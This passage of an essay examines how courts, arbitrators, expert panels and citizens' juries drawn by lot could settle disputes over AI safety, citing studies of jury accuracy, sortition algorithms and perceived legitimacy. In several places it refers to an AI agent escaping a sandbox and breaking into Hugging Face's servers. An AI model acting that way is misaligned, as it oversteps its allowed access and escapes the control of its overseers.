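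Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a description of expert testimony based on a psychological study. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws had no detectable effect on whether the judges would admit the testimony. In court, a lawyer would point out the flaw, so the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. But nobody can point out flaws in an AI test if the developer has not disclosed the test.

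The legal test may matter less than the judge who applies it. Cheng and Yoon (2005) looked at how often defendants moved cases from state courts to federal ones, where Daubert applied. If Daubert were much stricter than the older test, which looked only at general acceptance, defendants should have moved cases more often from states that still used the older test. They found no such difference.

### Experts who work for the judge

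A judge can also appoint an expert who is independent of both sides. In a survey for the Federal Judicial Center, Cecil and Willging (1993) found that only 20% of federal trial judges had ever done so, and about half of those had done it only once. Yet 87% thought such experts could be helpful in at least some cases. The judges said they seldom had a case that needed one and preferred to let the parties present their own evidence. They also had trouble finding neutral experts and arranging to pay them.

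The outcome nearly always agreed with the appointed expert's advice. That might be because the advice was good, but it also means one person has great influence over the case. A biased court expert might decide the case alone, whereas a drug advisory committee has ten or more voting members, so one member's bias has less effect.

A panel of neutral experts reduces this danger. In 1996 a federal judge, Sam Pointer, appointed four scientists to examine whether silicone breast implants caused diseases of the immune system. Two years later the scientists reported no convincing evidence that the implants did, and other judges used their findings. A judge in an AI case could appoint a similar panel to read a developer's logs under seal. She would have to find members who had not worked for the developer or its rivals, and the panel would need to finish in much less than two years.

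### Proof, ruling and appeal

In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. This standard treats wrong rulings for either side as equally bad. A civil court will not normally find a defendant liable on a 10% probability of danger, even if missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm.

Courts have more flexibility before trial. When a plaintiff asks for a temporary order, a California judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This test is probably the closest an ordinary court comes to managing a risk before it causes harm.

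A judge will probably decide California's claims without a jury. The state's supreme court ruled in 2020 that a judge alone decides government suits for penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and judges also handle orders to end a nuisance. The judge would have to explain the findings in writing if either side asked, whereas a jury normally gives no reasons. Some of the private suits could go to juries.

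If the losing side appeals, the appeals court reviews the case without holding a new trial. It decides questions of law for itself but mostly defers to the trial judge on facts and on which experts to hear. It can therefore correct a judge's misreading of public nuisance law, but it will probably let stand a mistake about how an AI agent escaped from a sandbox unless the evidence clearly contradicts the judge's finding.

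### The vaccine court and autism

A specialized court can learn a subject by hearing many similar cases. The US vaccine court, created by a 1986 law, is part of the Court of Federal Claims. Its judges, called special masters, decide without a jury whether a vaccine injured someone. They are lawyers, not scientists, but nearly all their cases are about vaccine injuries. A government fund pays successful claims, and families don't have to show that a manufacturer was careless. The fund also normally pays a losing family's lawyers if the claim had a reasonable basis.

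More than 5,000 families told the court that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The court grouped the claims in 2002, and the families' lawyers later chose test cases. Three special masters each heard one case on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could cause autism in combination with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in other vaccines. They considered evidence from 28 experts and more than 900 medical articles. In February 2009 all three ruled against the families. The appeals ended in 2010, and three more test cases, on thimerosal alone, failed the same year.

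The rulings agreed with large studies that had found no link between vaccines and autism. The families relied on a Dublin laboratory that said it had found measles virus in the intestines of autistic children. Stephen Bustin, an expert on the laboratory's method, had examined its records for a separate lawsuit in Britain. He showed that it was detecting DNA, which measles virus does not contain, so the samples must have been contaminated. This was some of the best evidence on the laboratory's work, and it came from records made available through a court process. Readers could not have found the problem from the laboratory's published paper.

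Inspecting raw records could be just as valuable in a dispute about an AI developer's tests. The rest of the example is harder to apply. The special masters could draw on studies of hundreds of thousands of children, and an answer about one vaccine helped resolve thousands of claims. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control, and a ruling about one model might be of little use in judging its successor. The autism cases also took more than six years to produce a first ruling, even in a court designed to be quick.

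### Waiting for a ruling that may never come

Federal civil cases that go to trial now typically take about three years to get there. At that pace, a suit filed in November 2026 would reach trial in late 2029. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the models in the Hugging Face case would probably be long obsolete by then. A ruling could still influence how developers run tests if they still ran them in much the same way.

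Large nuisance cases can take far longer. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and other California cities and counties joined the suit. The case went to trial in 2013, an appeals court upheld much of the judgment in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

Very few cases go to trial. Galanter (2004), in *The Vanishing Trial*, found that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. It has since dropped below 1%. Judges dismiss many of the other cases or decide them on written evidence, so not all of them settle. In the two federal districts that Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009) studied, about two-thirds of cases settled, well below the 95% that people often quote.

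A settlement can compensate victims and change a company's behavior, but it usually leaves the disputed facts unresolved. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that, before the states sued over ChatGPT, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. If OpenAI settled with California on similar terms, the state might obtain stricter testing rules without anyone establishing what the company knew before July.

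### The advantage of suing often

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, argued that courts favor organizations that use them repeatedly, even when every judge is honest. A repeat player knows the procedures, employs specialist lawyers and can withstand losing a case. It can also plan for future cases, settling those likely to set an unfavorable precedent and fighting those likely to set a favorable one. Someone who sues once in her life needs the money and has little reason to care about the precedent.

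OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, so it is well placed to settle the strong cases and contest the weak ones. Suppose 100 people sue, and 40 have strong cases. The company settles 36 of the strong cases and contests the remaining 64 suits, and the judges rule correctly every time. Plaintiffs win only 4 of those 64, or 6%. A lawyer who read only the rulings would badly underestimate the share of complaints that had merit.

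Later studies found that stronger parties had an advantage in some courts but not in others. Wheeler and colleagues (1987) found that stronger parties did only about five percentage points better than weaker ones in a century of decisions by 16 state supreme courts. Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999) found a much clearer advantage in the federal appeals courts, especially for the US government. In the US Supreme Court, Sheehan, Mishler and Songer (1992) found little advantage after accounting for the justices' ideology. Win rates are hard to interpret because the parties choose which cases to settle, and Galanter's theory predicts that they choose strategically.

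Albiston (1999) looked for that strategy in early cases under a US law on family and medical leave. Employers won most of the published rulings, while workers with good claims often settled and so set no precedent. The same could happen with AI, where the law is unsettled and the first few rulings will be unusually influential.

State governments are repeat players too, with their own lawyers and no pressing need for money. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that several states are cooperating over the Hugging Face breach, which lets them share the work of understanding it. The imbalance is much greater for a private plaintiff like Jane Doe.

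### Settling it privately

Two companies can also take a dispute to a private arbitrator, whose decision binds them, or to a mediator, who helps them reach an agreement but cannot impose one. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, an article from JAMS, a company that sells both services, recommends mediation for cases like the Hugging Face break-in. It argues that only a few engineers understand what happened, and that damages for one attack will not prevent the next. In joint sessions with neutral experts, the companies could agree on an account of the events without publishing their secrets. They could then make binding commitments about testing and about warning each other.

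JAMS has an interest in recommending its own services, but it accepts that mediation cannot replace a forensic investigation or the rights of people who did not take part. It also accepts that an authoritative public finding has to come from a court, a regulator or an independent investigation.

Arbitration produces a ruling, often faster than a lawsuit, and the parties can choose an arbitrator who understands AI. Colvin (2011) studied nearly 4,000 employment cases at a large US arbitration provider and found that those decided after a hearing took about a year on average. But workers won 31.6% of cases against employers who appeared once in the data and 16.9% against those who appeared repeatedly. They won even less often when the same employer had used the same arbitrator before. Larger employers may have better lawyers or settle more of their weak cases, but an arbitrator who depends on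 repeat business also has a reason to please the party likely to return.

Courts can overturn an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, and not because the arbitrator got the facts wrong. The proceedings are usually confidential, so other developers and the public may never learn what went wrong. Arbitration also requires consent, so OpenAI and Hugging Face could agree to it, but they could not use it to stop California from suing.

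## How juries drawn by lot decide technical disputes

Jurors drawn by lot serve only once, so unlike arbitrators, they have no repeat business to protect. Few have worked for an AI developer. But most know little about AI, so they depend heavily on whoever chooses the question and presents the evidence.

Outside the courts, juries drawn by lot are usually called citizens' juries or citizens' assemblies, and they nearly always advise a government or company on policy.

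### The two-stage lottery

Unlike a court, the organizers of a citizens' assembly can't order people to serve. They usually invite thousands of people at random, and then draw the panel from those who volunteer (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*).

A Swiss assembly on AI held in November 2025 chose its members by lot. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking part of the country. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organizers drew 40 members from those 177.

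The second draw needs quotas because volunteers are not typical of the population. Suppose 100 people volunteer for a jury of 12, and 80 of them have degrees. A simple draw would usually seat nine or ten graduates. Quotas can balance the jury, but they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If the organizers want six people with degrees and six without, each graduate has a 7.5% chance of a seat and everyone else has a 30% chance.

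When a jury must meet quotas for age, sex, region and education at once, a volunteer whose combination of traits makes the quotas hard to fill may have almost no chance of being selected. Older software added people one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to make a quota impossible to meet later. In one case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats. With equal chances, each would have had a 6.4% chance of selection, but the software gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less.

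Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, works in two steps:

1. It builds a set of complete panels that meet every quota and gives each panel a probability. It chooses these probabilities to make the lowest chance that any volunteer has as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
2. It draws one panel at random using those probabilities.

In the same case, LEXIMIN gave every volunteer a chance of at least 2.6%.

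*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes a different ideal, in which every panel that meets the quotas is equally likely. Drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas would achieve this but take far too long, so the paper provides a faster method with the same result. The choice of algorithm matters most for groups without a quota, such as people who work in AI, because it affects how many of them get seats.

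### Who says no

Most people invited to serve decline. In 2026 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia invited 5,000 people to an assembly on AI and care in old age, and 7.5% applied, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. In Switzerland 2.5% of those invited offered to serve. The Swiss organizers thought the technical subject might have discouraged people who did not feel familiar with AI from answering the questionnaire.

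For *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, Jacquet (2017) interviewed 34 people who had turned down invitations to three Belgian assemblies. About 3% of invitees had responded positively. Some of those interviewed were absorbed in their private lives or had other plans. Others disliked public meetings, felt alienated from politics, thought the assembly would have no effect, or considered themselves unqualified. Feeling unqualified would probably keep even more people away from a dispute about an AI agent's logs.

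The wording of the invitation has some effect on whether people accept. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of a letter inviting 14,999 Austrians to discuss lessons from the pandemic. Stressing the value of different perspectives raised the odds of acceptance by almost a fifth compared with asking for ideas and solutions. But it worked mainly on people who had finished high school, who were already much more likely to accept.

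Bechtold and colleagues also found that attendees believed more strongly than other Austrians that they controlled their own lives, averaging 3.95 on a five-point scale compared with 3.50 in a population survey. Quotas for age and education would not correct this difference, and organizers seldom measure such traits before the draw.

Higher pay probably attracts more volunteers, though the best-known example does not isolate its effect. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn invited 10,000 people to join a council that would give away €25 million of her money. Haselmayer (2025), in *Participation in the Good Council*, reports that members received €1,200 a weekend, twelve times what Austria's climate assembly had paid. Of those invited, 14.2% registered, compared with a normal rate of about 5%. But worldwide news coverage and the chance to distribute so much money may also have attracted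 volunteers.

The volunteers were unrepresentative despite the money. The share of people with university degrees was 2.3 times as high among them as in the population, and the share with only compulsory schooling was 0.4 times as high. But 126 people with only compulsory schooling registered, more than enough to fill the 12 seats that matched their share of the population. Haselmayer found that money was a stronger motive for the unemployed and for people with little interest in politics, so it may well have brought in some who would not otherwise have registered.

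Paying 40 jurors at this rate for two weekends would cost €96,000, much less than the AI access METR used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

The council also had a quota for opinions. About 87% of the people who registered thought wealth in Austria was unfairly distributed, so the organizers reserved roughly a quarter of the seats for people who thought it was fair, to match their share of the population. A jury on AI could balance its members' opinions of AI companies in the same way, if volunteers answered honestly.

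### What it would take to buy a jury

Kleros and Accord draw jurors by stake, which lets a rich attacker buy a better chance of selection. In a lottery of residents, money cannot buy extra chances, and nobody knows in advance whom to bribe. Suppose that 10% of the population is corrupt and that a jury of twelve decides by majority. The probability of drawing at least seven corrupt jurors is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{12-k} \approx 0.00005$$

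or about once in 20,000 draws. If 20% of the population is corrupt, it happens about once in 256 draws, and at 30% about once in 26.

California has roughly 30 million adults. Bribing a tenth of them with $1,000 each would be impossible to keep secret and would cost $3 billion, more than 20 times the $139 million that a false ruling was worth to the developer in the UMA example.

This protection depends on the voting rule. If the jury must be unanimous, a single corrupt juror can block a ruling. If 10% of the population is corrupt, 72% of juries would have at least one corrupt juror.

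Relying on volunteers weakens the protection much further. Suppose only 1% of the population is corrupt, but all of them volunteer, compared with 3% of everyone else. The corrupt then make up a quarter of the pool, and without quotas they win a majority about once in 67 draws. If nobody could decline, they would win one less than once in 100 billion draws. The same problem can arise without bribery, since a developer's shareholders, or activists who want to stop AI altogether, might volunteer at very high rates.

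Volunteers can also lie to improve their chances. In the Austrian council, 126 people with only compulsory schooling were competing for about 12 seats, and 502 people with degrees for about 8. A graduate who hid her degree would have been roughly six times as likely to get a seat. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) shows that LEXIMIN can be very vulnerable to such lies, because it raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. The paper proposes a rule that avoids both very low and very high chances.

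The organizers could cheat too. One safeguard is to publish a numbered list of panels that meet the quotas and pick one in public with lottery balls.

A briber could avoid paying 3 million people by promising money only to those who end up on the jury. Offering $100,000 to each of twelve jurors would cost at most $1.2 million. A lottery doesn't prevent this, so the jury would need the protections that courts use, such as criminal penalties for bribery and, in some cases, keeping jurors' names secret. A secret ballot would offer only limited protection, because the briber could pay all twelve jurors if the ruling went in the briber's favor.

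### Choosing what jurors see and hear

A company that can't influence who sits on the jury may still influence which question the jury answers. For example, a jury would say no if it were asked whether anyone died or was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, but it might find against OpenAI if it were asked whether the company took reasonable care.

Meta had considerable influence over an October 2023 forum on AI chatbots. It selected the four participating countries and collaborated with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the event (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants considered 38 prepared proposals on topics such as whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. They did not consider whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

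The forum also had safeguards. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the expert witnesses. Software ran the small-group discussions, managing the queue of speakers and prompting people who had not spoken. Using software limits what a biased facilitator can do, though its developers still decide how it steers a discussion.

After the weekend, more participants in all four countries thought AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. Participants may have learned things that justified a better opinion, or the materials may have made AI look better than it is. Chang and colleagues compared them with a control group that did not deliberate, which helps rule out outside news as the cause but can't show which of these two explanations is right. To find out, the organizers would have to give different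 groups different briefings.

The Swiss assembly let its members choose their own issues, which makes it harder to steer them by how a question is framed. But the host was a center for AI research, and one of the members' proposals was long-term funding for research. They might have proposed this under any host, though a host with no interest in the outcome would have removed the doubt about its influence.

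In a trial, each side can call its own witnesses and challenge the other's. An assembly usually has no opposing parties, so nobody has the job of pointing out what the briefing omits. For a dispute about an AI system, the organizers could let the developer and its critics each choose some witnesses.

### The accuracy of trial juries

Trial juries provide most of the evidence on how well ordinary people decide disputed facts. For *The American Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel (1966) asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases. In 19% the jury was more lenient than the judge, and in 3% it was harsher.

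Eisenberg and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the study with about 300 more recent trials and found essentially the same rate of agreement between judges and juries. They also found little sign that complex evidence explained the disagreements. If juries struggled with difficult evidence much more than judges did, the two should have disagreed more often in complex cases.

But a judge and jury can agree and both be wrong, especially if the same witness misled them. Some agreement also happens by chance. Judges in the first study would have convicted 83% of the time, and juries convicted about 67%. Two adjudicators who convicted at those rates without looking at the evidence would agree in 61% of cases.

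Disagreement is more informative because it puts an upper limit on accuracy, as it did for the AI safety researchers. If judge and jury disagree in 22% of cases, their average accuracy can't exceed 89%. Spencer (2007) applied similar reasoning to the newer trials and estimated that the juries were right in no more than 87% of them.

Some disagreements about verdicts may come from different standards of proof rather than different views of the facts. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that judges need less proof than juries to convict. If both thought a defendant was 85% likely to be guilty, the judge might convict and the jury acquit. In a dispute about an AI model, asking a jury for its estimate of the risk separately from its verdict would show whether a disagreement was about the risk or about the threshold for the verdict.

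### Jurors and scientific evidence

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that jurors may rely on an expert's credentials when they can't follow the argument. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed people a trial about whether chemicals had made a worker ill. Impressive credentials made the expert more persuasive when he used complicated language, but made little difference when he spoke plainly. In an AI case, the witness with the best credentials and the most technical vocabulary might well work for the developer.

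Jurors also miss flaws in research. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a description of a trial in which an expert presented his own study. Participants rated the study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when it had a confounding factor or when the experimenter could have biased the results. The Florida judges in Kovera and McAuliff's earlier experiment did not clearly do better.

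Deliberation may help jurors understand technical evidence. Hans and colleagues (2011) had 60 mock juries watch a trial in which experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA. Most jurors understood the main points, although some misunderstood the statistics. Jurors' comprehension improved somewhat after they deliberated.

The DNA trial is probably the closest of these to a dispute about AI. A jury could plausibly decide whether an agent's logs show that it entered another company's servers, if two competent experts had read the logs and explained them differently. The jury would be much less reliable if only the developer's expert had read them. Experiments with DNA evidence can't show whether jurors would be good at estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

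### Public deliberations on AI

Meta held the first of its forums in 2022, on the metaverse, its name for shared virtual worlds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that this forum had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. The 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes a later forum, in which 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should deal with users.

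These numbers are large, but the participants were not a random sample of the public. For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov recruited from panels that people had chosen to join. The 1,545 participants were 39% of those invited to deliberate and 9.4% of those YouGov interviewed. Both percentages exclude people who never joined a YouGov panel.

Other organizers have held at least five deliberations on AI since October 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers a poll on Colorado's AI law, and its *People Shaping AI* covers a forum on AI agents involving Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. In Snohomish County, Washington, residents advised their local government on its use of AI.

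| Date | Deliberation | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Stanford poll | 202 across the US, 52 in Colorado | Rules for AI that makes decisions about people |
| November 2025 | Industry-Wide Forum | 503 in the US and India | How companies should design and deploy AI agents |
| November 2025 | Swiss assembly | 40 | AI policy in general |
| Spring 2026 | Snohomish County assembly | 29 or 40 | AI in county government |
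| April–June 2026 | North Rhine-Westphalia assembly | 78 | AI and care in old age |

Sources differ on how many residents took part in Snohomish County's civic assembly on AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40 residents and more than 1,000 hours of collective work, while Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* gives 29 residents who worked for around 40 hours. At 40 hours each, 29 people would work about 1,160 hours, which fits New America's total better than the 1,600 hours that 40 people would work.

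These groups made recommendations or gave opinions on policy, such as the Swiss assembly's proposal for a federal AI office, but none ruled on a specific safety dispute. The Industry-Wide Forum probably came closest to a safety judgment. Its participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it with safeguards, such as requiring a user's approval before the agent completes an action. Their views give some indication of how much risk they would accept, but not of whether any company's agent was safe enough.

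The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a recommendation that Britain establish a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. Landemore (2026), writing with Audrey Tang in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to help slow the race to build more powerful models. Landemore and Tang think evaluators who work at a developer's invitation and apply that developer's own thresholds can't reassure its rivals. Jurors drawn by lot might be more credible to rivals, but they would still need someone to verify what the developers were doing.

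Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, favors a narrower role for assemblies. Xiyue considers them well suited to deciding how much risk society should bear and to reviewing afterward whether institutions acted legitimately. They could also set limits on emergency powers in advance. Xiyue would not ask them to diagnose a technical incident, because that requires speed, specialized knowledge and information that may be dangerous to share.

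The objection that juries are too slow is strong during an attack but weaker afterward. METR took about a month to publish its findings on the Hugging Face break-in, and a court may take years, so a jury meeting over two weekends would not be the slowest part of the process. Jurors' lack of expertise is a more serious obstacle. They can weigh two explanations of a log, but they can't search thousands of transcripts for something both experts missed.

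### Volunteer juries on Weibo and Douyin

User juries already decide individual disputes on two of China's largest social media platforms, Weibo and Douyin. The jurors vote on whether content breaks the rules, without seeing one another's votes. This shows that groups of ordinary users can routinely rule on cases. It is much weaker evidence for juries drawn by lot, because these jurors are volunteers, and people who enjoy judging posts may differ a great deal from those who don't.

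Yu (2025) interviewed 15 of these jurors. Civic duty motivated them, but some also treated the work as entertainment, or as small unpaid tasks that might lead to something better. Yu argues that the system has limited democratic legitimacy because it leaves out important parts of a jury trial, such as deliberation. Voting separately prevents one persuasive juror from misleading the others, but it also prevents them from correcting a juror who has misread the case. Such a mistake is more serious in a ruling on a safety incident than in a ruling on one post.

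An American experiment suggests that people who serve on such juries tend to approve of them. In Micek and Solovey's *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation* (2024), both liberal and conservative jurors thought the process was fair and were satisfied with the outcomes. Users who saw jury-moderated posts viewed them much as other users viewed posts moderated by Reddit's appointed moderators. But the experiment measured what people thought of the system and its effect on political polarization, not how often the juries applied the rules correctly.

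## Which adjudicators people accept as legitimate

A ruling may settle little if the losing side rejects it. In experiments on social media moderation, Americans accepted expert panels more readily than ordinary juries of users, but they accepted larger lay juries with tested knowledge about as readily as experts. In one of those experiments, whether people agreed with a decision mattered far more than who had made it. The evidence on AI safety comes mostly from opinion polls, in which people usually rate independent experts highest and AI companies poorly.

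### Accepting a ruling you dislike

Surveys can measure whether people see an adjudicator as legitimate, but they can't answer the moral question of whether it has a right to rule. People might accept a panel only because they don't know that a developer is paying for it. Estlund's objection to rule by experts likewise depends on whether a reasonable person could reject the experts' authority, not on how many people do.

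Legitimacy is also easy to confuse with agreement. Suppose a panel clears an AI model for release, and 60 out of 100 people agree with the ruling. If 58 of those 60 accept the panel's right to decide, but only 4 of the other 40 do, its overall acceptance is 62%. A second panel makes the same ruling and is accepted by 40 of the 60 supporters and 20 of the 40 opponents, or 60% overall, so the first panel looks slightly more legitimate. But if both panels had blocked the model, with only 40 people agreeing, and supporters and opponents had accepted each panel at the same rates as before, acceptance would have fallen to about 45% for the first panel and about 57% for the second.

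*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist James Gibson, who argues that the real test of an institution's legitimacy comes when people disagree with it. Political scientists call the goodwill that helps people accept unwelcome decisions *diffuse support*. The US Supreme Court drew on it when it decided the 2000 presidential election. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) notes that people complied quickly and the court's standing did not measurably suffer. But Gibson (2024) found that the court's 2022 ruling against a constitutional right to abortion substantially damaged its support.

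### Fair treatment and its limits

Research on *procedural justice* examines whether people judge an authority by how fairly it treats them as well as by what it decides. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, being treated fairly affected whether they saw the authorities as legitimate more than getting the result they wanted did.

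According to Pan and colleagues, people are more accepting when an authority takes time to explain its decision and when they have had a chance to give their side. Knowing that they could have spoken can make a difference, even if they never did.

In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), the experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only afterward, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the target rated it fairer than those who never spoke. This is a little worrying, because it means a developer could make a release decision more acceptable by holding a public hearing after it had decided.

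Fair treatment also has a limited effect on legitimacy. Pan and colleagues cite Tyler's own observation that many people equate legitimacy with getting the outcome they want, and other research showing that outcomes matter even more to people with strong moral convictions. Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed the research on policing and concluded that it had not established that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. People who already respect the police may remember their encounters as fairer.

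Most of this research is about people who dealt with an authority directly. In a dispute over an AI model, the developer would get a hearing, but nearly everyone else exposed to the risk would learn about the ruling from the news.

### Experts and juries on Facebook

Pan and colleagues ran their experiment on bystanders, American Facebook users recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 93 people gave usable answers. The researchers chose nine posts that divided opinion, three each on incitement to violence, hate speech and misinformation. Each participant saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up, one attributed to paid contractors, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. The researchers had in fact assigned the decisions at random, and they told participants this only at the end.

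After each decision, participants answered five questions on a five-point scale:

- Were they satisfied with how the contractors, algorithm, panel or jury had handled the decision?
- Could it be trusted?
- Could it be fair and impartial?
- Should Facebook keep using it?
- Should it be the authority that makes these decisions?

The total could vary by 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.68 points higher than juries and 1.81 points higher than algorithms. They also scored 1.02 points higher than contractors, but chance could explain that difference. (Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), a summary by the same researchers for the university's AI institute, reports that experts beat contractors too, which the paper's own test does not support.)

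Pan and colleagues had predicted that juries would beat experts, partly because surveys about courts tend to show people prefer juries to judges. But 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought nobody would vet the jurors carefully enough.

At the end, participants compared all four directly. Some named more than one, so the columns can add up to more than 100%.

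| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractors | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

About half of participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, yet it scored well below the experts on legitimacy. Half of those who trusted it least said it lacked human understanding. To be accepted as legitimate, an adjudicator apparently needs to seem competent as well as neutral.

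Only 8% of the participants who chose the expert panel as the most impartial gave its independence as a reason. Much of the argument over panels such as METR's is about independence from developers, but the public may not think about it until someone reports a conflict of interest.

Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect than any of this. Each step on a five-point agreement scale raised the legitimacy score by 1.87 points, slightly more than switching from an algorithm to experts. People at opposite ends of the scale differed by about 7.4 points. Agreement alone accounted for roughly 27% of the variation in scores.

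Agreement with the decision also mattered about equally for all four adjudicators. Pan and colleagues found no sign that an unwelcome decision reduced the perceived legitimacy of experts less than that of an algorithm, although a study of 93 people could easily miss a modest difference. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* found a similar pattern among 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, where agreement with the outcome raised legitimacy more consistently than anything else the researchers tested.

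### Improving a lay jury

Martel and colleagues dealt with this problem by telling all participants to suppose they disagreed with a jury's decision. In July and August 2023, they showed 3,000 Americans descriptions of juries that would decide whether online content was "harmfully misleading". Each participant used a seven-point scale to rate 20 juries on five questions adapted from Pan and colleagues, and also chose between the juries two at a time.

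The expert juries always had three members, who were specialists in the subject, professional fact-checkers or journalists. The lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, drawn from the platform's users, a nationally representative pool or a politically balanced group. Some lay juries were limited to people who had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. In both kinds of jury, members either discussed the content or judged it separately. The alternatives included for comparison were an algorithm, the head of the company and a coin flip.

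These ratings are for the most basic version of each, in which three jurors had no discussion and lay jurors had passed no test. A rating of 4 is neutral.

| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.4 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.2 |
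| Algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

People rated the head of the company as no more legitimate an adjudicator than a coin flip. That is a bad sign for AI, where a developer is usually the first to judge its own models.

The table also helps to explain why juries did badly in the earlier experiment. Pan and colleagues' juries consisted of Facebook users, who were the least popular lay jurors here.

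Lay juries did better with 30 members than with 3, but 3,000 members were no better than 30. The knowledge test and discussion also helped. A nationally representative jury with 30 members, a test and discussion scored 4.21, compared with 4.17 for specialists who did not discuss the content. Specialists who did discuss it scored slightly higher than both, at about 4.33. When participants had to choose between two juries, they picked the best representative jury 68% of the time and the specialists with discussion 66% of the time, effectively a tie.

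The comparison may slightly favor lay juries, because no expert panel had more than three members. Some people might have preferred a panel of 30 specialists.

Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above basic lay juries. The parties differed more over the best versions of each. Republicans rated the best lay juries above experts who discussed the content, Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated the two almost equally, at 4.01 and 3.98. Yet Republicans also rated lay juries in general higher when jurors had passed a knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans object to who the experts are, not to expertise itself.

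Building this jury for an AI dispute would be difficult. Volunteers for citizens' assemblies already tend to be more educated than the population, and a knowledge test would probably widen that gap. The organizers might have to teach people before testing them, which would give whoever wrote the lessons some influence over the result.

### Whom Americans trust on AI safety

Pollsters have asked about AI more directly, though usually without asking people to imagine an unwelcome ruling. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey on who should test AI systems before release. Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey, in which YouGov asked nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults who should generally have the final say when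 the government and AI companies disagree about safety. It also asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether "the model" was safe.

| Question | Independent experts | US federal government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should test AI for safety? (Vigers and Lall) | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? (Anthropic) | 43% | 20% | 15% |
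| Who should have the final say in safety disputes? (Verasight) | Not an option | 49% | 15% |
| Whom do you trust more to judge the model? (Verasight) | Not an option | 30% | 14% |

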